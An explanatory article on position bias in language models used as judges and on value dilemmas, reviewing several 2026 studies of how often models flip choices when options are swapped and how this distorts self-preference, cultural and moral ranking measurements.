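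How often a model picks the first text helps distinguish position bias from random choice. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first text 92.3% of the time when judging product descriptions by Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, which is far too often to be chance. When judging GPT-4's film summaries, GPT-3.5 picked the first text only 10.9% of the time in one run but 49% in another run on the same day, so a strong position bias in one run may be absent from another.

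### An apparent dislike that came from position

Llama chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time. The other models chose Llama's descriptions about 83% of the time on average, so Llama seemed to undervalue its own writing by 19.5 percentage points. But Llama's choice depended on the order of the options for 72% of the items, compared with 26% for the other models.

An item that position decides gives one win to each text, which pulls the overall share towards 50%:

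share = (1 − d) × c + d × 0.5

Here d is the share of items where position determined the choice, and c is the share of the remaining items on which the model-written text won. Solving for c gives the approximate figures in the last column.

| Who was choosing | Chose Llama's text | Position decided | Chose Llama's text when content decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 72% | about 96% |
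| The other models, on average | about 83% | 26% | about 94% |

Żatuchin calculated the gap from the item counts and got +0.019 in Llama's favour. Llama preferred its own descriptions about as much as the other models did, but its tendency to choose by position hid this.

Only four sets of texts had enough position data for this comparison. The average gap between how often a model chose its own text and how often other models chose it was −0.026 before the correction and −0.025 after it. The average barely changed partly by luck, because larger changes in the individual gaps cancelled out. Llama's gap rose by 0.214, Mixtral's fell by 0.119, and GPT-4's two gaps fell by a combined 0.093.

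The main test uses all 75 combinations and allows for each model's general leaning towards or away from model-written text. Models chose their own text 0.019 more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. Żatuchin calculates that the test had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 0.05, so any preference for a model's own writing is probably small.

The broader preference for model-written text is much harder to explain by position. When the options are swapped, position pulls every share towards 50%, so it can't have produced the 77% to 95% that GPT-4's descriptions received. Position could have decided at most 46% of the items where the share was 77%, and at most 10% where it was 95%. The models may still have been responding to something like length or polish, since swapping the order doesn't remove those differences. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

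### Ten cultural answers in ten positions

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) put each of ten options in every position equally often. It used 2,182 everyday dilemmas, such as how a family should share responsibilities. An OpenAI model wrote ten answers to each dilemma to reflect the values of ten cultural regions without naming them, and human reviewers checked that the answers were reasonable and distinct.

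All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often. Its share averaged 20.2%, compared with 10% under an even split, and ranged from 16.1% for Cohere's command-r to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Eastern European and Middle Eastern answers averaged under 6% each.

Position had a smaller but nontrivial effect. When models chose the Confucian Asian answer, it was first in the list 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. When they chose the Eastern European answer, it was first 15.5% of the time and eighth 6.4% of the time. Each answer appeared in each place about 3,700 times, so models chose the Eastern European answer about 8.7% of the time when it was first and 3.6% when it was eighth.

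Rahman and Salam call these effects negligible because Cramér's V was between 0.051 and 0.088, on a scale from 0 (choices spread evenly over the positions) to 1 (all choices in one position). "Negligible" understates an effect that more than doubles an answer's chance of being chosen. Even when listed first, though, the Eastern European answer was chosen far less often than the Nordic one.

The position figures also combine all 17 models, which could hide opposite biases. Suppose half the models choose the first answer 20% of the time and the last 2% of the time, the other half do the reverse, and all of them spread their remaining choices evenly. Each model would have a V of 0.135, above the 0.10 cut-off for negligible effects. In the combined data, the first and last answers would each be chosen 11% of the time, and V would be only 0.017. This concern is realistic because model families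 differ in which end of a list they favour.

Hidden habits like these could not have created the preference for the Nordic answer, because the order of the options was balanced, but they could distort comparisons between models. Command-r's 16.1% could reflect a content preference as strong as Claude 4 Sonnet's 30.6% if command-r had chosen by position on about 70% of the dilemmas. The Nordic answers may also have been more appealing for reasons unrelated to culture, since one model wrote them all. The study left out specialised reasoning models.

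### How often newer models flip

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, report how often 27 models from six developers make the same choice when the order of the options is swapped. They wrote ten dilemmas, each setting two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with little savings wants a resignation letter after a bad day at work, and the model can either write it as asked or first discuss the consequences with the user. Each model answered 21 wordings of every dilemma in both orders, giving 420 replies per model.

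The share of pairs in which a model made the same choice in both orders ranged from 0.50 for an early Llama 3 model to 0.97 for a Claude Opus model. Random answers would give 0.50, and always choosing the same letter would give 0. The average rose from 0.78 for the oldest version in each family to 0.84 for the newest, and all six families trended upward. The 1,649 Americans who answered the same dilemmas averaged 0.793, slightly below the newest models.

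The table shows six of the ten dilemmas. The models' majority shares include only choices that stayed the same when the options were swapped, and exclude the least consistent models.

| Dilemma | Models' majority choice | Majority share | Models' flips | People's flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient wants to replace chemotherapy with an alternative treatment | State the evidence against it first | 99.1% | 2.7% | 16.2% |
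| Resignation letter after a bad day | Discuss the consequences first | 98.4% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| Satire that uses gender stereotypes | Suggest replacing the stereotypes | 69.8% | 13.7% | 17.9% |
| Feedback on a weak novel | Say that it isn't ready | 87.1% | 24.6% | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous evidence that a company hid drug trial data | Advise expert review before publishing | 51.7% | 26.7% | 18.9% |
| Cheaper contractor or minority-owned one | Recommend the cheaper one | 65.0% | 29.6% | 17.8% |

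The models generally flipped less often on dilemmas where they agreed more with each other. Across all ten dilemmas, the rank correlation between the majority share and the flip rate is about −0.79. But on the satire dilemma, the models split about 70 to 30 and still flipped only 13.7% of the time, which suggests that several consistently favored opposite answers.

Models and people also tended to flip on different dilemmas, with a rank correlation of only about 0.15. People took nine seconds longer on average over pairs where they flipped. Mitic and colleagues interpret this delay as a sign that people were nearly indifferent between the options, but they treat the models' flips as a measure of position bias, although a nearly indifferent model would also flip easily.

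*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that, on exam questions with one-letter replies, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as repeating the same prompt did in two of three closed models. Mitic and colleagues reduced variation between runs by using temperature 0 where they could. Their description of the audit gives no reasoning settings, so the improvement across versions could come from reasoning, other training or both.

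### Rankings that change with the order

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much less stability in moral judgements. The researchers showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. The researchers turned reasoning off, read the first-token probabilities, and checked whether one ranking of the seven wrongs could explain a model's choices at each severity level and with the options in each order.

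The choices formed a ranking in 36 of 60 cases. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with three of its six comparisons unchanged. In one of Grok's comparisons, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second-least bad.

This test is strict because a ranking of seven items rests on 21 pairs, and a reversal in one close pair can change the ranking. The extremes were steadier, with physical harm among the two worst wrongs in 28 of the 36 rankings. Human raters had also judged the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty at every level, so comparisons between the two were probably easier.

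When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders and all six severity levels, the averages gave nearly the same ranking for four of the five models, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 rankings or failed rankings behind it, one for each combination of order and severity level. Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created a structure that the models' individual choices did not have.

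That conclusion is probably too strong, because they averaged over severity as well as order. Averaging over order can recover a real preference, but averaging over severity mixes different examples and can produce a ranking that doesn't describe any one set of them. Averaging over order within each severity level would show whether a stable ranking remained. The same caution applies to the good fit of utility models, which also depends on pooled answers.

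### Which choices survive

The clearest pattern is that models keep the same choice after a swap when one option is much better than the other. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, on pairs of texts with known quality scores. Position bias appeared mostly when the two scores were close. Inconsistent rankings and flipped choices rose together (a correlation of 0.928), so many of the inconsistent rankings in the moral study may also come from close pairs.

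The value-ladder study by Ajayi and colleagues shows the same contrast within one model. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the stronger version of an outcome over a weaker one 99.0% of the time, averaged over both orders. By the formula above, position could have decided at most 2% of those pairs. When the model compared the versions with unrelated outcomes, fewer than half of its win-rate curves were coherent. The researchers kept only ladders that another model could order reliably, so the direct comparisons were easy by design.

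Longer lists can include more options that a model rates almost equally. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that flips became more common as the number of options in classification tasks rose from 2 to 20. With 20 options, more than 90% of flips involved at least one of the model's three strongest candidates. If the models in CCD-Bench behaved similarly, the position of the options mostly shifted their choices among a few appealing answers.

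The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models flip less often. Newer versions flipped less on the value dilemmas, but *LLMAdBench* (2026) found frequent flips in eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These models compared chatbot replies that contained advertising, and they were allowed to call a tie. Their verdicts changed after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% of the time for the most stable model. A change from a win to a tie also counted, so these rates are not directly comparable with those on two-option dilemmas.

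Extra context may make choices slightly more stable. In the same study, verdicts changed 28.9% of the time when the advertising was labelled and 33.9% when it wasn't. But flip rates still reached 29.6% on the detailed dilemmas of Mitic and colleagues, so detail alone does not make a choice stable.

Reasoning has inconsistent effects too. It reduced position lock in several models and made GPT-5.4's preferences more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found that with reasoning, the share of coherent curves rose only slightly for Claude Opus 4.6, from 76.0% to 80.1%, and fell for the open model GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested questions about social stereotypes with the options in both orders, and found that turning reasoning off lowered the flip rate of one 9-billion-parameter model.

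The same study shows that a model can have a low flip rate without making stable choices. A decision model called Jev had a flip rate of 1%, but it almost always answered that the information was insufficient. Another model, Laya, almost always chose one of the two groups in the question. On one item, it gave the answer "A" a probability of 0.83 when "A" meant poor people and 0.84 when it meant rich people.
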